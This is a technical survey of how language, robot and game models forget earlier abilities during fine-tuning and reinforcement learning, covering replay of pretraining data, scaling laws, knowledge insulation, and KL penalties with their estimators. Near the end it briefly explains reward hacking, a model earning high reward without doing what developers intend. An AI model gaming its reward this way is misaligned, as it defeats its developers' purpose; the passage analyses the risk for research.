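For Kimi K2, a more recent model with a trillion parameters, Moonshot AI used hand-picked samples instead of random pretraining text. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the RL stage covered many kinds of task at once, including mathematics, programming, safety and creative writing. The developers added a supervised loss on the selected samples to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks.

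The RL loss for Kimi K2 already discouraged large changes, but only relative to the policy that had produced the current rollouts. Such a penalty limits each update, but many small updates can still take a model far from where it started. The supervised loss used the same kind of samples throughout, so it kept pulling the model back towards them.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits this loss with substantially better generalisation across domains. The report gives neither the coefficient nor scores from a run without the loss, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Choosing samples by hand should avoid many of the problems with web text, but a small curated set also covers fewer of the abilities a model might lose.

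### A scaling law for replay

The best measurements of how much replay a model needs come from supervised training. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including mathematics exercises, emails, legal documents and program code, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. The combinations came to 1,500 runs.

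They measured forgetting by the increase in the model's loss on pretraining text. In each run they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind, since training beyond that point mostly memorises the examples. For each kind of text, one formula fitted the results well (the symbols here differ slightly from the original):

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{C\,D^{u}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{v}} + E$$

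$D$ is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens available, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The constants $C$, $B$, $E$, $u$ and $v$ depend on the kind of text. Forgetting decreases with model size and increases with the amount of new data, because with more data the model trains for longer before it reaches its best checkpoint. Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger.

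For mathematics exercises, the fitted values are $C = 389$, $B = 9{,}135$, $E = 0.06$, $u = 0.44$ and $v = 0.74$. When the 41-million-parameter model is trained on 30 million tokens without replay, $D^u$ is about 1,950 and $N^v$ about 430,000, so the fraction is 389 × 1,950 / 430,000, or 1.76. Adding $E$ gives an increase of 1.82. With 1% replay, $1 + Bp$ is about 92, so the model forgets as little as one with 92 times as many parameters would without replay. The fraction shrinks by a factor of $92^{0.74}$, or about 28, and the total increase is 0.12.

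The same calculation for other settings gives these increases in loss:

| Share of pretraining text | 41M parameters | 1.27B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An increase of 1.82 means the model gives a typical token of web text about a sixth of the probability it did before. An increase of 0.12 means a drop of only about 11%.

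Replay matters less when the new text resembles the old. For Wikipedia articles, $B$ is only 287, and the formula predicts that 1% replay reduces the smallest model's increase from 0.17 to 0.11.

The constant $E$ remains no matter how much text is replayed. Bethune and colleagues explain that pretraining ends at a very low learning rate, which lowers the loss further. Fine-tuning then uses a higher rate, which undoes part of that improvement and would do so even if all the data were pretraining text.

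The formula's average error is about 0.5% of the total loss, or 0.015 if the total is 3. That is much smaller than an increase of 1.82 but larger than the predicted difference between 1% and 5% replay for the 1.27B model. The loss is also averaged over web text, so it could hardly increase even if a model lost a rare ability.

### Why a small share can be enough

Replaying general text as just 1% of the training data can preserve a model's old behaviour. The model can usually distinguish a web page from a mathematics exercise, so it can learn to predict both without trading one off against the other. The theory by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan leaves out prompts, and in it 1% replay would preserve only a 1% share for the old behaviour.

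Small shares also work well on weights that the new task hardly needs. Suppose a weight $w$ starts at 0, its best value for the old task, and the new task slightly favours a value of 1. Let the old loss be $0.5w^2$ and the new loss $0.0005(w-1)^2$. Enough training on new data alone moves the weight to 1 and raises the old loss by 0.5. With 1% replay, training minimises

$$0.99 \times 0.0005\,(w-1)^2 + 0.01 \times 0.5\,w^2$$

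The lowest point is at $w \approx 0.09$, where the old loss has risen by only 0.004 and the new loss is just 0.0004 above its minimum. If the new task depended on the weight as strongly as the old one, with a loss of $0.5(w-1)^2$, the weight would settle at 0.99 and 1% replay would protect almost nothing. So a little replay can prevent incidental damage, but when two tasks really conflict, the model needs a much larger share of old data or some way to separate the tasks.

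Replay can even improve performance on the new task when data are scarce. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models on 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, mixing in a small share of pretraining text lowered the loss on held-out emails. The extra variety delayed memorisation and favoured patterns that generalise beyond the training examples. Too much replay raised the loss again because the models trained on too few emails. The benefit was clearest in small models, and in most settings the share of replay made little difference to performance on the new task.

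A 1% share requires little pretraining text. One run reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps of 32 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, and 1% of that is about 590,000 tokens. The text still has to be varied. In tests with the smallest model, Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. When the supply was small and the run was long, the model began to memorise the repeated passages and became worse at predicting other web text.

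### Does the 1% rule apply to RL?

The 1% figure may not apply to RL. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL usually damages old abilities more slowly than SFT does, so RL may need less replay. However, InstructGPT used far more than 1%, with general text making up eight ninths of the examples.

The two percentages differ partly because they measure different things. In supervised fine-tuning, both kinds of data share one loss, so a 1% share of the data is also a 1% weight. In InstructGPT, γ set the weight independently of the amount of data, and the large number of passages was needed to reduce noise. The right weight can also change during an RL run as the size of the RL gradients changes.

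Bethune and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss on the new data, which limited how far each model could drift. RL, by contrast, can keep sampling new answers for thousands of steps without reaching such a minimum, and performance kept falling in the longer InstructGPT run even with replay. The models Bethune and colleagues trained were also much smaller than most RL models. Their formula predicts that larger models need less replay, but the experiments didn't test this above 1.27 billion parameters.

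A developer could therefore start an RL run with a small share of general text and adjust its weight during the run. The model's loss on held-out pretraining text can guide these adjustments, and it takes little compute to measure because it requires no sampling. An average over web text could hide a decline in specific abilities, so the developer still needs benchmarks for those. Shen and colleagues instead replayed correct answers from the same run, which is meant to keep the model from forgetting how to solve the training problems.

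### When the original data are unavailable

Most developers who fine-tune an open-weight model can't replay its pretraining data because its makers never released it. One common substitute is data the model writes itself. Before the new training begins, the developer collects prompts that call on the abilities worth keeping and samples the model's answers, then mixes both with the new data. The other common substitute is public data from earlier instruction training.

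Replaying the model's own answers is closely related to a KL penalty. Training on samples from the base model penalises KL(base‖new) on the replayed prompts, and GRPO's usual penalty does not cover those prompts. If they resemble the old tasks, this divergence is the kind of distance that appears in Luo, Wang and colleagues' bound on forgetting.

These samples also have no average effect on the model until it starts to change, because a model's average gradient on its own answers is zero. With a small set of answers, the gradient won't be exactly zero, and a model that trains on them repeatedly may memorise them, as probably happened in the Self-SFT runs by Chen, Razin and colleagues. The answers in those runs also came only from the narrow task, whereas replay answers need to cover other tasks.

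In April 2026, Drayson (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*) used both substitutes to adapt Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's open 120-billion-parameter model. The aim was to teach it Welsh, British social norms and better use of the command line. The training was supervised, so it is not direct evidence about RL, and it used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

The mixture contained about 116,000 examples from nine datasets. Three of the nine were for replay:

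| Replay data | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers to chat and instruction prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Base model's longer reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 |
| Public instruction data from the base model's own training | 15,000 | 52.0 |

Together they made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line examples were long. The base model can answer with or without written reasoning, so the replayed chat answers included both forms to preserve that ability.

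After training, Jupiter-N had improved at the new tasks without getting worse on the general tests. Its score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on Terminal Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test. Its GSM8K score went from 93.6% to 94.0%. Its IFEval score stayed at 90.2% with reasoning switched on and rose by about a point with it off.

These results do not show that replay prevented forgetting, because Drayson did not train a 120B model without it. LoRA and a low learning rate could have kept the changes small on their own. GSM8K is also so easy for a model of this size that it may not detect losses in harder mathematics.

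Earlier trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model did include a run without the model's own answers. These are the scores with reasoning switched on:

| 4B model | IFEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data without synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New data with synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. The replayed prompts were about chat and instructions, so the simplest explanation is that replay mainly protects the abilities it exercises. But Drayson also changed the learning rate and other settings between runs, and warns against reading the table as a controlled comparison.

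A second set of trials, with reasoning switched off, shows that the amount of replay has to increase as new data is added. The 4B model scored 83.7% on IFEval before training and 80.0% after training with replay. When Drayson added Welsh conversations to the mixture, the model's score on the Welsh knowledge test rose from 29.3% before training to 37.5%, but its IFEval score fell to 76.9%. Drayson therefore added the public instruction data to the final mixture.

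### What replay costs

Replay takes extra compute. With eight passages per rollout, the InstructGPT runs took twice as long as runs without text, and with 32 passages they took several times as long. This was manageable in 2022 because the whole RL run for the 175B model used only about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Doubling a present-day RL run that uses more compute than pretraining would add much more. But replayed text needs no sampling, so it should add proportionally less compute when the rollouts are long.

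Replay can also slow progress on the new task. In the two-weight example, filling half the batch with old data cut the improvement per step to about a third. The effect is much smaller at 1% replay, but Bethune and colleagues still found that models needed more steps to reach their best checkpoint as the share of replay increased. In RL, Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found that too large a text coefficient can limit the final reward.

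Pretraining text can also bring back faults that RL had reduced. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues measured the share of answers that were both true and informative:

| Model size | GPT-3 (%) | RL without text (%) | RL with text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175B | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Replay removed almost three quarters of the improvement from RL in the 1.3B model, but only about an eighth in the 175B model. The web contains many of the popular misconceptions that the test covers, so replaying web text also rewards the model for repeating them. A small model may have less capacity to keep the two ways of answering separate.

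Replay pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour whether or not that behaviour was desirable, so it can also restore good behaviour. On a test of gender bias, the 175B GPT-3 model chose between "he" and "she" with an entropy of 0.735 bits, where 1 would mean no preference. The entropy was 0.618 after RL and 0.737 after RL with text replay.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the replayed text or adding synthetic instructions to it. Another option is to replay answers from the supervised model that RL starts from, which would pull the policy towards that model instead of towards raw web text. These answers would still need filtering, because they would include the supervised model's mistakes.

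## Training one model on web data and robot or game data

The mismatch between pretraining and later training is widest for robots and game-playing agents. A language model that trains on algebra problems still reads and writes text, but a robot model has to turn camera images into joint movements, which web pages rarely record. Most robot models learn this by imitating recorded demonstrations, which is a form of SFT. The clearest evidence about RL comes from games and simulated robot arms.

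### Minecraft skills that disappeared too early

An early example is *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), in which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on web video before RL. Such videos show the screen but not the keys the player pressed, so the team paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, from which another network learned to predict a player's next action using past frames alone.

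The RL stage used a version with 248 million parameters that had first been trained further to imitate early-game videos. The agent earned rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, starting with logs and planks. With a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without the penalty, it got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes.

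Baker and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting. The pretraining videos included players smelting iron, so the pretrained model may have had some chance of doing this once it had a furnace and iron ore. If that chance was 1% and the agent got the materials in only one episode in 1,000, it would smelt iron about once in 100,000 episodes, and RL would hardly ever reinforce the skill. Once the agent could get the materials in half of its episodes, it would smelt iron about once in 200 episodes, but only if training it to chop trees and make planks had not reduced the 1% chance.

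The penalty was the forward KL divergence from the pretrained model to the agent. Its coefficient β started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, so it halved about every 1,400 iterations. A high β kept the agent from fully pursuing the reward, while a low β did not protect its skills. The high initial β protected skills that did not yet earn reward, and the gradual decrease later let the agent depart from human play.

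The agents trained with and without the penalty also had different learning rates, which could explain part of the gap. Without the penalty, the agent did not even learn to collect logs at the standard rate, so Baker and colleagues used about a seventh of that rate, the best of five they tried. Each result also comes from a single run, and the team inferred the loss of later skills from the stalled progress.

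### The same problem in other games and with robot arms

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues measured such losses directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They divided a task into CLOSE situations, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR situations, which it reaches only by getting through the CLOSE ones. An agent that is good at FAR situations can lose that skill while it trains on CLOSE ones, even though the task never changes.

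Their simplest example uses a model with two weights, $w$ and $b$. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It observes a single number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Pretraining has taught it only the way back. A training step that makes it more likely to go right on the way out changes $w$ and $b$ in proportion to $-c$ and 1. This raises $wo + b$ in proportion to $1 + c^2$ on the way out and $1 - c^2$ on the way back. At $c = 0.1$ these are 1.01 and 0.99, so the agent unlearns the way home almost as fast as it learns the way out. At $c = 1$ the way home is unaffected. Forgetting got worse as the distance to the apple grew, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip, where training would have corrected it.

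The main experiments used RL in three larger environments:

| Environment | What the pretrained agent could do | What it had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Imitate a rule-based bot, but rarely leave the first level | Survive and go deeper |
| Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game | Play from Room 7 onwards | The rooms before it |
| RoboticSequence, four jobs for a simulated arm | The last two: remove a bolt from a wall, push an object around a wall | The first two: hammer a nail, push an object |

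Wołczyk and colleagues compared four remedies. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. Episodic memory keeps old experience in the pool of data that the RL algorithm trains on. The other two, behavioural cloning and kickstarting, both penalise the KL divergence from the pretrained policy, but in different situations $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{stored}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

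$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kickstart}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Cloning uses stored situations from the old training, while kickstarting uses situations the agent encounters during the new training. The NetHack scores below are averages over 1,000 games played with the last checkpoint of each run. The pretrained agent scored 5,218.

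| NetHack training | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| RL from the pretrained agent | 647 | 1.02 |
| With EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain RL left the agent with about an eighth of the score it started with. Kickstarting doubled the score, but it failed completely in the other two environments, where the pretrained agent had not learned the opening stages and the new agent was made to copy useless behaviour. Cloning applied only to situations that the pretrained agent had mastered, so the new agent was free to learn the rest. With cloning, the robot arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time, whereas plain fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch.

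The penalty in the Minecraft work resembles kickstarting. It probably suited that task because the pretrained model could already chop trees and make planks. Even in NetHack, kickstarting protected the agent's skills only in situations it encountered. The game contains a box-pushing puzzle, Sokoban, several levels down. When Wołczyk and colleagues started agents directly at the puzzle, those trained with kickstarting had trouble keeping the skill, while those trained with cloning kept practicing it on stored games.

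After 100,000 steps, the robot arm's success at pushing an object around a wall had dropped to zero, although the agent still gave high probability to some of the correct actions, so a partial loss was enough to ruin the skill. Larger networks did not reliably forget less, but all of them were small (the NetHack agent had 33 million parameters), and none of these agents had learned from general web data. The remedies can hold an agent back if the pretrained policy is poor.

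### Web and control data in one batch

Joint training puts web data and control data in the same batches. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Gato this way from the beginning. *A Generalist Agent* describes Gato as one network of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks, including chat, image captions, Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. All the data was converted into tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces for text and 1,024 more tokens for continuous values such as joint torques, one for each range of values.

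Control data made up 85.3% of the training sequences, or about 437 in a batch of 512, and text and images made up the other 14.7%. These shares understate the influence of text, because the loss included only text and action tokens, not the agent's observations. If a tenth of the tokens in control sequences were actions, the 6.7% of sequences that were pure text would supply about 80% as many training targets as all the control data.

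Gato reached at least half the expert score on over 450 of the tasks. It learned entirely by supervised training, although specialist RL agents had produced most of the control data. Sharing one network across tasks seems to have lowered its performance. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. The Atari-only network also saw far more Atari data per step, so limited capacity is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

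Pretraining on text and images helped with some control tasks but not others. Reed and colleagues pretrained smaller versions of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on different parts of the data and then taught them new tasks. Pretraining only on text and images helped in a 3D navigation task with natural-looking images. It did not help with balancing a pole, and it made learning worse on a robot assembly task, but neither task used images. Reed and colleagues do not report a text-only version of Gato, so it is unclear how much the control data harmed its language.

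In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind fine-tuned vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, to control a robot arm in an office kitchen. The models had already been trained on web data. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs each movement as a short string of numbers, with 256 possible values for each direction of motion. Robot demonstrations made up about half of the training mixture for the versions built on PaLI-X and about two thirds for the one built on PaLM-E. The rest was the original web data.

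Brohan and colleagues also trained versions of PaLI-X on robot data alone to test how much the web data helped. The table shows average success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Training | 5B model (%) | 55B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data, no pretraining | 9 | not tested |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42 | 52 |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 44 | 63 |

Pretraining made by far the largest difference. Keeping the web data clearly helped the 55B model, which did as well or better in all six categories. For the 5B model, success with easy unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but success with unfamiliar backgrounds fell, and the average gain of two points could be due to chance. The web data did not teach the robot any new movements. Brohan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model remembering concepts from the web, although they tested this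 memory only through the robot's behaviour. They give no results for other mixing ratios, so RT-2 does not show whether the small shares that work for text would be enough for robots.

### Protecting the backbone from action gradients

RT-2 generates its actions one token at a time, and the 55B model produced only one to three actions per second. Many newer robot models therefore add a small network, called the action expert, that generates smooth movements directly. The action expert uses attention to read the activations of the pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. Its weights start out random, and gradients from its errors flow back into the backbone.

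A small example shows why this can do harm. Suppose the backbone produces an activation $h = 1$, the expert multiplies it by a randomly initialized weight $v$, and the correct action is 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(vh - 1)^2$, the gradient on the backbone's activation is $(vh - 1)\,v$. If $v$ starts at −0.5, the gradient is 0.75, so training lowers $h$. If $v$ starts at 0.5, the gradient is −0.25, so training raises $h$. The random starting value of $v$ therefore determines which way the backbone changes, regardless of what $h$ represented before. If the software blocks the gradient to $h$, only $v$ changes, and it moves to 1.

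Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, built a training method on this idea in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. With the expert's gradients blocked, the backbone would not learn about robots from the expert's training. They therefore train the backbone to predict a compressed version of the robot's actions as ordinary tokens, while the expert learns the same actions as continuous movements. The backbone also trains on general image and text data. When the robot acts, the backbone still processes the images and the instruction, but the expert produces the movements, so the backbone does not have to generate action tokens one by one. Since each loss affects separate weights, the losses do not need to be carefully balanced.

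Freezing the backbone did not work because its web training had not given it the features a robot needs. Success fell as low as 0%. The company's earlier model, π0, let the expert's gradients reach the backbone and often ignored instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Insulation adds about 20% to the compute per step, but total compute is lower because the model needs far fewer steps.

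The advantage was less clear on public benchmarks. On DROID, a set of tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another model, OpenVLA-OFT.

Web data could partly replace insulation. Models that let the gradients through also followed instructions well if they were trained partly on image and text data. That data mattered most when the robot had to move objects it had not seen in training. Driess and colleagues used only imitation learning, so their results do not show how much damage gradients from an RL reward would do.

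### Actions written as words

Another approach is to make the robot data look more like web data. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite robot demonstrations as text, with a subtask, a rough plan such as "move left", and then distances as ordinary numbers. The paper's model, VLM2VLA, is Gemma-3-12B-IT fine-tuned on this text with LoRA and no web data. Before the fine-tuning, Gemma already assigned a much higher probability to such text than to the rare tokens that many robot models use for actions.

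To check whether the wording mattered, they trained a second version the same way but replaced the digits with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. The table gives scores on questions about images.

| Benchmark | Gemma before training | Actions as words | Actions as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college subjects) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
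| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

Both versions kept most of their abilities, so LoRA probably did more than the wording to preserve them. The wording had a larger effect on what the robot could do. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, the version with words succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%. A model can therefore keep its knowledge for answering questions and still fail to use it when controlling a robot.

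Some other robot models scored very low on the same tests. OpenVLA, a 7B model that learned from robot data alone, scored zero on ten of 12 benchmarks. But it scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of a test where it got zero in English, so some of the zeros probably came from answers in the wrong format. Physical Intelligence's 3B model π0.5 scored only 10.0 on TextVQA even though its training included web data. Hancock and colleagues conclude that joint training does not guarantee retention. But they do not give scores for the model π0.5 started from, so the size of its loss is unknown.

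Writing actions as words is slow. VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each short series of movements, while π0 can issue commands ten times a second. VLM2VLA also controlled only the position of the robot's hand, not its rotation, and relied on Gemini to check whether each subtask was complete.

### Robot models in 2026

Developers of recent robot models still add image and text data to prevent forgetting. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes open software for building such models, warns that a vision-language model trained only on actions tends to lose earlier abilities within thousands of steps. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports clear gains in handling objects when image and text data stay in the mixture. Developers can also try to repair a model afterwards. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) does this without further training by merging the robot model's weights with those of the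 original vision-language model.

Forgetting may be much milder once a model has learned from a lot of robot data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports this for models that learn further tasks in sequence. This is consistent with the heavier losses above, which occur when a vision-language model first learns to act, a much larger change than going from one robot task to another.

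*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a November 2026 review, still describes the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training as thin, and the insulation experiments as the clearest controlled result. There is even less evidence about RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with imitation on OpenVLA, they tested only whether the model could still handle drawers, not whether it kept what it had learned from the web.

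## Penalising distance from a reference model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to keep training on human preferences under control. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model that RL started from, but it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ earns the average reward minus β times the reverse KL to the reference:

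$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the policy that maximises this, start from a target that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r$ in the objective, the reference terms cancel:

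$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 7.4 for the correct answer. Its weight becomes 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48, compared with 0.8 for all the wrong answers, so its probability rises to 1.48/2.28, or 0.65. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability rises above 0.99.

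Because the penalty only rescales reference probabilities, an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. An answer that it gives once in a million would reach only about 2% at β = 0.1, even if it were the only correct one. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, which preserves variety but also any bad habits that don't affect the reward.

The penalty also limits the reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best policy's gain in average reward is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. In the example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.42 and 0.47, and half their sum is the gain of 0.45. No other policy with a reverse KL of 0.47 can be right more than 65% of the time. (Sullivan and Koller's limit on reward under a cap on language drift is a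 similar trade-off.)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit from samples of the base model alone, for a 1B model that writes summaries and a 7B model trained to answer safely. PPO, GRPO and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, all earned much less reward than the limit at every KL tested. Sampling many answers and keeping the best came close, but at the largest distances it required almost 10,000 samples per prompt. Current RL algorithms therefore move a model further than necessary for the reward they gain.

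### Estimating the penalty from samples

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the rollouts. It runs the reference model over the tokens that the policy generated and compares the probabilities the two models gave to each one. Three estimates are common, known as k1, k2 and k3. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

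$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

If the policy chooses tokens A and B equally often, while the reference chooses A 25% of the time and B 75%, the true KL is 0.144.

| Estimate | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

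Both k1 and k3 estimate the KL correctly on average, and k3 is less noisy here, so many developers prefer it. But differentiating a good estimate of the KL does not necessarily give the right gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model samples that answer. Software that only differentiates the estimate misses the second effect.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines what happens when each estimate of the KL divergence is used in the loss. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so adding k1 to the loss adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. The gradient of k2 is correct on average, even though k2 itself is a biased estimate of the KL. The gradient of k3, the estimate GRPO uses in its loss, follows the forward KL instead of the reverse KL.

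With a forward KL penalty, the best policy instead gives each answer a probability of $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c - r)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table gives the probability of a wrong answer in the earlier example, where the reference is wrong 80% of the time.

| β | Reverse KL penalty (%) | Forward KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
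| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.8 |

The two penalties barely differ at β = 0.5, but at low β the forward KL preserves far more of the reference model's behaviour. GRPO's penalty may therefore preserve more of that behaviour on the training prompts than its stated objective would, but with somewhat lower reward.

The match with forward KL is exact only for single-token answers. In longer answers, each token also affects which tokens come later, and Tang and Munos show that a penalty calculated separately for each token ignores this effect. If an opening word leads to text to which the two models assign very different probabilities, the full gradient makes that word less likely, but the token-by-token version does not. One remedy is to penalise each token using the log-ratios of all the tokens from that one onward.

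In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much these errors affect real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics at four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and either subtracted the estimate from the reward or added it to the loss.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
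| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL for each token | stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward probably happens because subtracting k3 can push the policy further from the reference. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy now gives it 0.01. To pull the policy back, training should make the token more likely. For this token k1 is −3.9, so subtracting it raises the reward and makes the token more likely. But k3 is 45, so subtracting it lowers the reward and makes the token even less likely.

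Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. The science results are some evidence that a correct gradient helps outside the training task, but they cover only three subjects. Raising β lowered performance with both options.

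These results hold exactly only when the rollouts come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that rollouts from an older policy bias the gradients of all three estimates, though k2's gradient is usually the least biased. The paper also combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which makes both the value and the gradient unbiased for on-policy data.

### What the penalty leaves unprotected

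The penalty is computed only on prompts from the RL run, so it does not directly limit the KL divergence on old tasks, which appears in the forgetting bound by Luo, Wang and colleagues. Adding old-task prompts to the penalty would help, but the developer would then need a sample of prompts for the abilities worth keeping, as with replay.

The penalty also preserves only what the reference can already do, such as the Minecraft skills it learned from video. Solutions that the model first discovers during RL need another safeguard, such as replay.

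A penalty on distance also does not correct a bad reward. A model can still learn to earn a high score without doing what the developers want, which is called reward hacking. If the reward for an answer is 0.5 too high, the best policy multiplies that answer's weight by an extra $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor, so a weak penalty leaves a model much more exposed to errors in the reward.

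### Dropping the penalty or keeping it

Several influential recipes from 2025 dropped the penalty, including DAPO, an open-source RL system. According to *Scaling Up RL*, their developers reasoned that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so holding it there makes little sense. The penalty can also slow learning, and it requires running a second model over every rollout. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT even without the penalty.

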